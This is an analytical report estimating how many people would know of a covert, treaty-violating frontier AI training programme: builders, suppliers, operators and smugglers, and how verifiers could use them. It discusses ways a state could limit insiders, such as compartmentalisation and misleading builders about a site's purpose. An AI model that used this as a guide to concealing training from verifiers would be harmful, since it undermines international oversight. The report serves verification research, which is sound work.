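# How many people must know about a covert frontier AI training effort

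## Why the number matters and what counts as knowing

A covert training effort is a programme that trains a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence), or something close to one, while hiding this from the parties to an international agreement that forbids or limits such training. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations (single arithmetic steps). It would also require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

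A state might sign such an agreement and then cheat. The verifier, meaning the state or international body that checks compliance, can count chips, watch power lines, study satellite images and hope that somebody talks. Its chance of hearing from someone depends partly on how many people could reveal that the state was secretly training a frontier model. A careful government might find ten people it can trust, but it would be surprising if ten thousand people stayed silent for years.

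How many people must know depends on what the work involves. A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Setting the weights takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, with fast links between them, a large electricity supply and cooling equipment. In pre-training, the chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the data a little better. Post-training turns this predictor into a usable system through worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good score. The project needs people to build the site, obtain the chips, replace the ones that fail, prepare the data and write the training code, and these jobs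 give them very different views of the whole project.

### Who counts as knowing

Headcount means everyone who does work for the effort, whatever they know about it. It can be a poor guide to how many people know the secret. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

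A person is witting if she knows that the effort trains a frontier model and that the state is hiding it. An engineer who leads the training run at a site she knows is undeclared is witting. A lorry driver who delivers cement for what looks like a warehouse is unwitting, because nothing he knows would reveal its purpose.

The partly informed fall between these groups. Nobody has told them the purpose, but they know facts from which an expert could infer it. For example, a technician might install very fast links between thousands of chips in a building that his employer describes as a centre for inference, which is the running of a finished model. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so the links don't match the employer's description. The technician may never notice the mismatch, but a specialist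 who asked him the right questions would.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification method that relies on partly informed employees, who may know things that contradict the state's declarations without being aware of any violation. It suggests that inspectors show employees the declarations about their own work and ask whether these are accurate. A partly informed employee could then become witting in an afternoon, even if no one inside the programme had told him anything.

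These definitions fit one case poorly. A researcher may know that she is training a frontier model but believe that the authorities have declared it. She counts as partly informed because she doesn't know the effort is undeclared, though she could find out by checking the list of declared sites. She is nearly as useful to a verifier as a witting colleague, and perhaps more useful, because nobody has asked her to lie. An estimate that counts only witting people will therefore be too low wherever inspectors can talk to staff.

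### Two kinds of exposure

A secret can come out through public exposure, when the world learns of it, or through foreign discovery, when a rival government learns of it. Foreign discovery counts even if the rival government says nothing, which it may do to protect a source or to save the knowledge for a negotiation.

If the verifier is a rival government, foreign discovery alone counts as success. An international inspectorate may also depend on foreign discovery. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment as a case in which the IAEA drew on intelligence from member states. Records of foreign discovery may stay in closed archives for decades, so a history based on press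 reports of public exposure will tend to overstate how long secrets lasted.

An insider can cause either kind of exposure in several ways. She may disclose the secret deliberately because she thinks the project is wrong or dangerous. A foreign intelligence service may recruit her through money, pressure or an appeal to her convictions. Or she may carelessly let something slip to a friend, on a professional networking site, or in an interview where her story does not match a colleague's. Only a witting insider can deliberately disclose the whole secret, but an unwitting one can still let something slip, and a partly informed recruit can be quite useful to a foreign service, which can supply the expertise she lacks.

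*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) offers some evidence on why people disclose deliberately. It studies a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons, often mixed with others, and only 13% did so anonymously. They tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies as the process went on. Four of the thirty received death threats. Because the lists include only people who spoke out, the sample cannot show what share of those who see wrongdoing stay silent, which is what a verifier would most like to know. If most whistleblowers do act for moral reasons, a government that screens its staff for belief in the project removes many of the most likely informants before work begins.

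### Person-years

Each witting person is a risk for as long as she holds the secret, so person-years (one person holding the secret for one year) are a better measure than the peak number of people who know. A programme in which 50 people keep the secret for ten years accumulates 500 person-years, as does one in which 500 people keep it for one year. If every witting person has the same small chance of exposing the secret in any given year (the leak rate, p), the two programmes run the same risk, although one has ten times the peak count.

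Staff turnover raises the total because people who leave still know the secret. Suppose a programme runs for five years with 200 posts whose holders know the secret, and 15% of them leave each year (a purely illustrative rate) and are replaced by newcomers who must also learn it. The people in post account for 1,000 person-years of knowing the secret. The 30 people who leave each year, 150 in all, spend an average of two and a half years outside the programme before it ends, which adds 375 person-years. In total, 350 people learn the secret, although only 200 hold these posts at any one time.

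Treating former and current employees as equally risky is a simplification that could overstate or understate the risk from former employees. They are out of reach of the site's security officers and may have left with a grievance, but their knowledge becomes outdated and their pensions may depend on their staying silent.

A covert AI project must stay secret for longer than its training run, which may last only a few months. Two hundred people keeping the secret for a 100-day run come to about 55 person-years, but a full count also includes the time before and after. The witting planners must keep quiet while others build the site and engineers prepare the run, and everyone must keep quiet afterwards for as long as discovery would still harm the state.

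### Three reference programmes

How many people an effort needs depends on its size. Three example programmes, with 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, span the range that matters.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so we assume they achieve 40% of that rate over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds. One chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the totals below. For the power column, we assume the whole site draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

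| H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Site power | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 14 MW | about 3 days |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 140 MW | about 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.4 GW | about 42 minutes |

These assumptions are fairly cautious about computing. Baker and colleagues say utilisation of around 50% is common in training. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and a lower numerical precision, at which the chip works faster. They therefore calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s would reach their prohibited threshold in 1.2 days instead of three. By either calculation, even the smallest of the programmes could exceed the proposed limit within a week of switching on.

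The power figure is rougher. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws 20 to 50% more power than its computing equipment, mostly because of cooling. A site figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip therefore leaves about 0.9 to 1.2 kilowatts for the chip and its share of the server and network, which is plausible for H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site using them would draw less power for the same capacity and be easier to hide.

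Scher and colleagues cite training compute estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two models they class as near the frontier of 2025. The programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use seven to nine times as many operations as either. There appear to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so it is uncertain how close each programme would come to the present frontier. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability also falls as algorithms improve, by a factor of about three each year on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite.

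Customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A programme using ten thousand would take less than a thousandth of that total, and one using a million would take about a fifteenth. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) approaches the same question from chip production. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and many of the rest probably could be too. That leaves about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The paper judges that a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but cannot be ruled out. A programme with a million would therefore need nearly every missing chip in the world.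 Otherwise, it would have to run on chips the verifier already knows about and give a false account of their use, which would involve different people and a different lie.

### What treaty proposals expect of insiders

Verification schemes rely heavily on insiders. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier research. The draft offers whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for them and their families, and safe passage out of the country. It also voids any non-disclosure contract that would silence them.

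A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours of the request. But the inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty's technical body would also pass everything it receives to both governments, including the accused one, which could make it hard to keep the promise to protect an informant's identity.

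The same authors rate methods for finding hidden chips in another country. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful at every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, whereas satellite images are much less useful at 1,000 and aren't listed as useful below that. On this rating, insiders matter most at small sites, which leave little for a satellite to see. But those sites presumably also have the fewest insiders, which the rating doesn't account for.

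Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to give evidence of compliance by itself. One relies on security features inside chips and two on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence work. These three could start soonest, since much of the hardware still needs years of development. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these three layers unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A state might confine the secret to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under watch.

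In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks whistleblowers first among the eight. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect such projects, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective.

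This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher is an author of three of the four works and all four offer expert judgement rather than tests. Scher and colleagues come closest to giving a reason when they write that even a carefully compartmentalized state project (one that tells each worker only what their task requires) will "likely involve many personnel". They do not estimate how many, or how many of those would understand the work.

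Automation could reduce the number of people who must know. Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a covert project would need computing power but hardly any human experts. The reduction would depend on the kind of project, though. Baker and colleagues say that a false declaration about a known project involves researchers, officials and whoever defeats the monitoring equipment. An undeclared data centre also involves the people who build, maintain and guard it, those who design and set up the cluster, the suppliers of chips and energy, and the staff who handle its money and contracts. They expect that people might still have to build and maintain the site even if engineers were fully automated.

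## The people who build the data centre and supply its chips and power

Most people who work on a new AI data centre clear land, pour concrete, or install pipes and cables, and leave before anyone trains a model there. The best evidence on their numbers comes from sites that American companies are building openly. One of these, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is almost exactly the size of the largest reference programme. Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the campus's eight buildings hold 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.

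### What each trade can see

Land agents, lawyers, developers and local officials are involved first. They learn how much land and power the project needs, but often not who it is for. In Hood County, Texas, a developer plans a 2,100-acre data-centre campus called Comanche Circle, and nobody has publicly revealed which company will run it (Texas Tribune, 2026). Two firms are planning a one-gigawatt campus elsewhere in the state for an "unidentified tech company", according to EnergyCapital HTX's *Woodlands-based Lancium teams up on West Texas data center campus*. An official who deals with an unnamed client therefore has little reason to suspect a secret programme. Permit files can still reveal a lot. The air-permit application for Abilene's first two buildings contained blueprints, which Epoch AI lists among its sources. A government could keep such files from the public, but some officials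 would still have to read them.

The next group is the excavator operators, gravel layers, paving crews and concrete drivers. At Abilene they began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was nearly finished 13 months later. These workers see a very large shed but little of what will go inside it, and many don't care. Daniel Gonzalez, a truck driver with 25 years' experience, delivered a concrete box of electrical parts to Abilene's second Stargate site. He told Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, that he spends little time thinking about what is being built there.

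Electricians and turbine technicians build the power supply, often while others are still working on the building shells. At Abilene, the power supply took longer to finish than the first buildings. The smaller substation can deliver 200 megawatts (MW). The larger one, rated at 1 gigawatt, was unfinished when the first building began running in September 2025 and looked complete only in July 2026. Anyone who knows a substation's rating knows roughly how much electricity the site will use. An electrician connecting 140 MW to a building will know it isn't a warehouse, even if the employer calls it one, but might guess that it is a smelter or a bitcoin mine.

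Pipefitters, welders and plumbers install the cooling. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so anyone who knows the number and size of the chillers can estimate how much power the computers use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of whole sites this way from satellite photographs. A foreman with the equipment list could do it more accurately, but he wouldn't know whether the computers train models or run finished ones.

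The crews who install the racks and cables know more because they handle the servers. They can identify and count the chips and see how they are connected. At this stage, a technician may notice that the links are much faster than inference needs. Installation can be quick. Oracle's first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was long enough to fill the first building with about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units.

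Commissioning engineers come last and test the whole system under load. For another Stargate site in Texas, Epoch AI allows six months after construction for installation and commissioning. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, an article sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, describes how power use at Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, rises and falls as the chips work, pool their results and start again. Thousands of chips go through this cycle in step during a training run, so an engineer who has seen the pattern before might recognise it from the electricity meter alone.

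The verifier would often need only the site's location, although the argument so far assumes that it must also know what the site is for. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of all but the smallest clusters, so if a plumber mentions the AI data centre where he worked last year, the verifier only has to check whether it is on the list of monitored sites. Anyone who knows that a site will hold AI chips is therefore partly informed, even if they have never heard of the agreement. The state can avoid this only by telling its builders that they are building something else.

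Builders also attract attention for reasons unrelated to the secret. When Chow investigated safety at Abilene, he found three reports of broken legs in the federal safety regulator's files and, in the sheriff's records, 14 emergency calls from the first site since December 2024. Two drivers had sued contractors. Despite having signed non-disclosure agreements, two electricians spoke to him on condition of anonymity about the heat and about managers who called cold drinking water a luxury. A covert programme would have a similar rate of injuries and grievances, probably higher if it was in a hurry. An authoritarian state could keep these complaints and accidents out of the courts and newspapers, but would find it harder to stop workers from complaining to their families.

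### Counting the builders

Companies like to announce construction jobs, so there are plenty of figures, though many are forecasts made to please local voters. For Abilene, a reporter told Texas Standard that about 6,000 people were working there, and that the number fluctuated. In January 2025, eight months after land clearing began, there had been just over 1,000, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The same article gives OpenAI's own forecast for a hypothetical five-gigawatt campus, which was 14,000 construction jobs in Texas. Microsoft expects more than 6,000 at the peak of its two-gigawatt project in Pecos, as reported by Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*

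Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has the longest series of workforce forecasts. *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, forecast a peak of 5,000 workers. A year into construction, Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reported 3,700 workers to date and still forecast 5,000, by June 2026. A Bloomberg article, also published in the Butler Eagle as *AI ‘man camps’ offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas*, gives 5,000 to 7,000 for a planned 2.3 gigawatts. In July 2026 Meta raised the plan to five gigawatts and the forecast peak to more than 7,500 workers, according to ConstructConnect (2026). Hochtief, the parent company of Meta's contractor Turner, gives about the same number.

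The last column of the table below shows workers per megawatt. Abilene's computers draw 824 MW, which is multiplied by 1.3, Epoch AI's usual factor for cooling and other overheads, to get the power of the whole site. The other rows use the capacities that the companies announced, and the companies may not all mean the same thing by capacity.

| Site | Power | Peak construction workforce | Workers per MW |
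|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | about 1,070 MW | about 6,000 | 5.6 |
| Microsoft, Pecos | 2,000 MW | over 6,000 (forecast) | 3.0 |
| OpenAI's hypothetical campus | 5,000 MW | 14,000 (forecast) | 2.8 |
| Hyperion, earlier plan | 2,300 MW | 5,000 to 7,000 (forecast) | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Hyperion, plan of July 2026 | 5,000 MW | over 7,500 (forecast) | 1.5 |

The ratios differ by a factor of almost four, and much of the difference is probably due to how fast each site is being built. Meta more than doubled the planned capacity of Hyperion but raised the peak workforce by only about half. The same crews can build one part after another, and the head of a company that houses them told Bloomberg they might stay for 10 to 15 years. Abilene's builders expected to finish in about two and a half years, so more of them had to work at once.

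Two well-known sites don't fit in the table. In Dickens County, Texas, where Galaxy Digital is converting a bitcoin mine into a 1.6-gigawatt data centre, the operator of a workers' camp projects that the camp can house 1,500 people. That is about 0.9 beds per megawatt, but the number of workers may differ from the number of beds, since some may live elsewhere. There seems to be no public figure for the peak construction workforce at Colossus. xAI says that it employs "almost 3,000 locally", from electricians to cooks, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*, but that figure includes both builders and permanent staff at several sites.

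A peak headcount also leaves out people who left before the peak or arrived after it. Oracle told Chow that by June 2026 some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours at the first Abilene campus. That is 2,500 hours each, or about a year of 50-hour weeks. It implies an average of about 3,700 people on site over the 25 months since land clearing, which is consistent with a peak of 6,000. The total of 8,000 is about 1.3 times that peak. Microsoft's plans for data centres in Texas, quoted by Gizmodo, allow for 11.8 million hours of work and a peak of 2,892 jobs. If Microsoft's builders also work 2,500 hours each, about 4,700 people will pass through, or 1.6 times the peak. Oracle's count may leave out people like Gonzalez, who come for an hour to drop off a load.

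Hours of work are a better guide to a covert programme than peak workforce, because they depend less on how fast the state builds. Abilene took nearly 19,000 hours per megawatt up to June 2026, with some of the fitting-out still to do, so 20,000 is a reasonable round number. Some sites will need fewer hours. xAI didn't have to build a shell for Colossus because it used a former appliance factory, and it had Colossus running 122 days after announcing it, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*.

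### Utilities, equipment makers and neighbours

A data centre that draws grid power needs the help of the people who run the grid. The chief executive of the Memphis utility told Fortune (2025) that it must by law study each request for service, because a large new load can threaten everyone else's supply. xAI asked for 150 MW and then for another 150. In July 2024, according to the computing specialist Lockwood, the site had only 8 MW, and its substation could carry up to 50. So the utility's planners had to know where the load would be, how large it was and when it would arrive. A state-owned utility can obey an order without asking what it is for, but its engineers still need this information. Planners would learn least from the smallest reference programme, because an ordinary factory might also use 14 MW.

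A site that makes its own power needs equipment makers instead. At Abilene, GE Vernova and Solar Turbines are each supplying half the turbines for a 360.5 MW gas plant, according to Lockwood. In Memphis, xAI rents turbines from Solaris, and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, calculated that xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book, or 1,140 MW. A supplier will notice a customer of that size, and its investors may too. Regulators can also count the turbines at a site. By July 2026, Mississippi regulators had found 69 temporary turbines at xAI's power plant in Southaven, more than double the number the company had acknowledged, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

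Local institutions also get involved. The Memphis chamber of commerce gave xAI a team of five people, held at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project and sent out a postcard with the logos of nine public agencies, according to Thomas's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce’s Push for Elon Musk’s xAI*. A covert programme wouldn't send out a postcard, but it might still deal with several of the same agencies. It would also need local firms. Meta's contractors in Louisiana include more than 160 businesses from the state, and dozens of food vendors bring meals to the site.

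Neighbours would notice a data centre being built in a remote place. The camp in Dickens County could nearly double the county's population. Local sales tax receipts almost tripled in three years, and residents now queue at the grocery store. Even in a large economy, big projects take workers from other builders. About 58% of firms responding to a contractors' association's national survey said data centres had increased competition for labour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026). That figure reflects hundreds of projects together, so a single 140 MW site near a big city might have no visible effect.

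### Chip networks and how investigators found them

Chip makers, server assemblers, freight companies and customs officers handle the chips, which are the most revealing part of the order. A government with its own chip factories, or with chips it bought before an agreement began, may need almost no outsiders at this stage. A government that has to buy chips abroad against the rules needs people who know they are breaking the law. American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China, and the cases give some idea of how many people that takes. Most of the details that follow are allegations that no court has yet tested.

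The chip-smuggling groups in these cases are small. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that in August 2025 prosecutors charged two men over exports worth tens of millions of dollars, which allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces a Florida case with four defendants. In Operation Gatekeeper, authorities arrested two businessmen and seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

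Smuggling schemes involving larger sums don't seem to need many more people. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names three men, one of them a fugitive, in a scheme whose sales TechRadar puts at $2.5 billion. In late September 2026 prosecutors charged one Californian, Greg Lui, with smuggling hardware worth more than $300 million, though they also mentioned unnamed co-conspirators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one of his purchase orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. At eight chips to a server, that is about $35,000 a chip. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, nearly enough for the smallest reference programme, and $2.5 billion about 70,000. These conversions are rough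 because both cases also involve other chips.

A further case against three people brings the American prosecutions to six, with 16 people and one company charged. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that counts 17 defendants in six investigations, so these are probably the same cases. They average fewer than three people each. More people must have known, since prosecutors charge only those they can identify and build a case against, and buyers in China are mostly out of reach. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of newer chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Networks that haven't been caught may be smaller than these, or may just have had better luck.

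Where investigators have explained how they found a suspect, they relied largely on records and routine checks. The Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity at Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. Investigators then asked Nvidia for its sales records, inspected the company's premises with the Singapore authorities and interviewed its chief executive. They have announced no charges against it. In the other three-person case, Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be buyers failed its checks and got no chips from it. The indictment of Lui relies on bank records and emails, including an email in which a co-conspirator allegedly confirmed that all 27 servers had gone to China. None of these accounts mentions an insider who came forward, though prosecutors would have good reason to keep one secret.

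A smuggler knows the chips are going somewhere forbidden, but he may have no idea what the buyer will do with them. Catching him shows that chips are missing and perhaps who received them, but investigators would still have to find the site.

### Estimates for the three programmes

The reference programmes assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, plus 10% for the rest of the site, which also comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Sites with newer chips could be smaller, since Abilene needs only about 1.05 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

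At 20,000 hours of labour per megawatt, the three programmes take about 280,000, 2.8 million and 28 million hours to build. If each builder works 2,500 hours, as at Abilene, roughly 110, 1,100 and 11,000 people work on them in total. Most of the ranges below extend further above these estimates than below them, because small sites need a crew from every trade however little work there is, and because workers may leave sooner than they did at Abilene. The peak number of builders on site depends on the schedule. A single Abilene building, which holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents, took 16 months. If the middle programme took the same time, it would have about 800 builders on site on average and perhaps 1,300 at the peak.

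There appear to be no public counts of the utility planners, equipment makers, chip sellers and officials who deal with one data centre. The column for suppliers and officials is therefore based on assuming that a few people at each supplier or agency know the size of the order, and that there are perhaps 10 to 30 such organisations for the smallest programme and a few hundred for the largest. The last column is also based on judgement.

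| H100-equivalents | Builders at the peak | Builders in total | Suppliers and officials who know the order's size | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 to 300 | 100 to 400 | 30 to 150 | 3 to 10 |
| 100,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 100 to 500 | 5 to 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 to 10,000 | 8,000 to 20,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 10 to 50 |

The witting column is so small because contractors work from specifications. A contractor needs to know how many megawatts to deliver, how much heat to remove and by what date, but not that the state is hiding a training run. The people who do need to know are on the client's side, and include whoever writes the specifications, whoever buys the chips, the officials who tell the utility and the permit office not to ask questions, and the head of security. Their number grows slowly with the size of the site, since one person can order a million chips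 as easily as ten thousand.

Far more people would be partly informed. If one builder in ten works on the racks, the network or commissioning, 10 to 40 people at the smallest site and 800 to 2,000 at the largest could give an expert good reason to suspect a training run. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, because nobody seems to publish a breakdown by trade. If the state tells its builders that they are working on an AI data centre, any of them could lead a verifier to it.

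## The people who keep a training cluster running

A training cluster has far fewer operating staff than builders, but unlike most of the builders, the operating staff stay for as long as it runs. Some see it in operation every day for years.

### Jobs and shifts

*Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* (Van Loo, 2015) divides a data centre's staff into people who run the building, people who run the computers, and guards. The building needs electricians, cooling technicians, cleaners, and operators who watch the alarms. Much of their work is walking around and checking for faults. James Waddy, a lead engineer at a data centre in Virginia, takes 30,000 steps a day, sniffing for burning equipment and feeling tubes for cracks (Hindustan Times, *What it's like to work in one of America's data centers*).

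On the computer side, hardware technicians replace failed chips, drives and cables, and network engineers look after the links between servers. Cluster software engineers maintain the programs that assign chips to a job, save its progress and restart it after a failure. They can do much of their work from another city. Field engineers from the equipment makers visit for repairs that the permanent staff can't do.

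Many of these posts need somebody at all hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one post takes at least 4.2 people. Holidays, sickness and staff training raise this to about five. A sample rota in Mission Critical, a trade magazine, likewise needs ten people to keep two on every shift.

A site needs fewer people if it leaves some hours uncovered. FacilitiesNet's *Operations Objectives Should Drive Data Center Staffing Decisions* puts the minimum for a standalone site with a single daily shift at five to seven people and a manager. Van Loo describes a data centre where guards watched the alarms and had to call technicians in. He thinks this is risky because one fault often sets off others before anyone arrives. His employer, the Uptime Institute, recommends keeping one or two qualified operators on site around the clock at critical facilities. A covert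 programme would have good reason to follow that advice. Even the smallest reference programme has $350 million worth of chips at $35,000 each, roughly the price in the Lui smuggling case, and it may not be able to buy more.

### Staff per megawatt

Companies say much less about permanent jobs than about construction jobs, and most of their figures are promises. According to Advisor Perspectives, the developers at Abilene guaranteed only 57 permanent jobs, though the local development corporation expected about 100 from the first phase alone. But Pitcock (2026), an Oracle executive, writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that Oracle's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people each as operations grow.

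Skinner reports job promises for three other projects. Microsoft expects "hundreds" of permanent jobs at Pecos, Meta more than 300 in El Paso, and Amazon 750 in north-west Louisiana. Meta's and Amazon's promises come with budgets, of $10 billion and $18 billion, instead of capacities. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of site capacity typically costs about $30 billion, roughly two thirds of which goes on computing equipment. Meta's budget would therefore buy about 330 MW if it includes the chips and 1,000 MW if it doesn't. The table converts Amazon's budget the same way, and is based on the assumption that Abilene's first phase means the first two of its eight buildings.

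| Site | Permanent jobs | Power | Staff per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, guaranteed minimum | 57 | about 1,070 MW | 0.05 |
| Abilene, first phase | about 100 | about 270 MW | 0.4 |
| Abilene, at Oracle's typical figure | over 1,000 | about 1,070 MW | 0.9 |
| Microsoft, Pecos | "hundreds" | 2,000 MW | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Meta, El Paso | over 300 | 330 to 1,000 MW | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Amazon, Louisiana | 750 | 600 to 1,800 MW | 0.4 to 1.3 |

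The lowest figure is implausible as a forecast, because 57 people could fill only about 11 round-the-clock posts, including guards, at a site that uses as much electricity as a city. Oracle had a reason to count generously, since it was answering people who doubt that data centres create jobs. A range of 0.3 to 1 person per megawatt seems reasonable for a very large site.

The few recorded figures are closer to the low end of what companies promise. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres, according to a 2024 report. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes a manager at NTT, a data-centre operator, who had about 150 staff for seven buildings in 2022. That is about 21 people per building, enough to fill four posts around the clock. But those companies can share specialists among sites. A covert site would have to keep its own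 specialists or share them with declared sites, which would let more people know it exists.

The ratio can't hold for small sites. At 14 MW it would give between 4 and 14 people, too few to fill even three posts around the clock. *The people challenge*, a 2021 Uptime Institute workforce forecast by Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, points out that every data centre, however small, needs an electrician and a hardware technician. Large operators also save labour by monitoring equipment with software and leaving some failed machines in place until a convenient time. Doubling the size of a site therefore requires less than twice the staff.

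### Failures and repairs

Repair work grows with the number of chips and is urgent during training. In most large runs, every chip must finish its part of a step before any can start the next, so one failed chip can halt thousands. The software then has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to known or suspected hardware faults. The unexpected interruptions averaged 7.8 a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day.

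More recent figures from Meta fall on either side of that. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day if each server holds eight. But they also say a job with 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. The higher rate may reflect the extra network equipment in a cluster that spans several buildings.

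On these figures, the smallest reference programme should expect 3 to 8 failures a day, the middle one 29 to 80 and the largest 290 to 800. A programme with newer chips would need fewer of them and might have fewer failures. With a million H100s, something would break every two to five minutes. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job with 100,000 GPUs could take ten minutes, so if every failure stopped all million chips, a single run would keep failing before it could restart. They divide the chips into groups and stop only the group with the fault. In their tests with 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%.

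Software now handles most of these failures. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers used to take turns on call and restart failed runs by hand. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, staff had to intervene significantly only three times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds a suspect machine, removes it, activates a tested spare and resumes the job. It kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time. Smaller organisations can automate this too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that replaces failed machines and restarts by itself.

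Some faults still need people to diagnose them. At Meta, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including chips that gave wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find one such fault. People also restart runs manually to change the code or data, which is mainly the job of the model's developers. These restarts made up about 17% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months.

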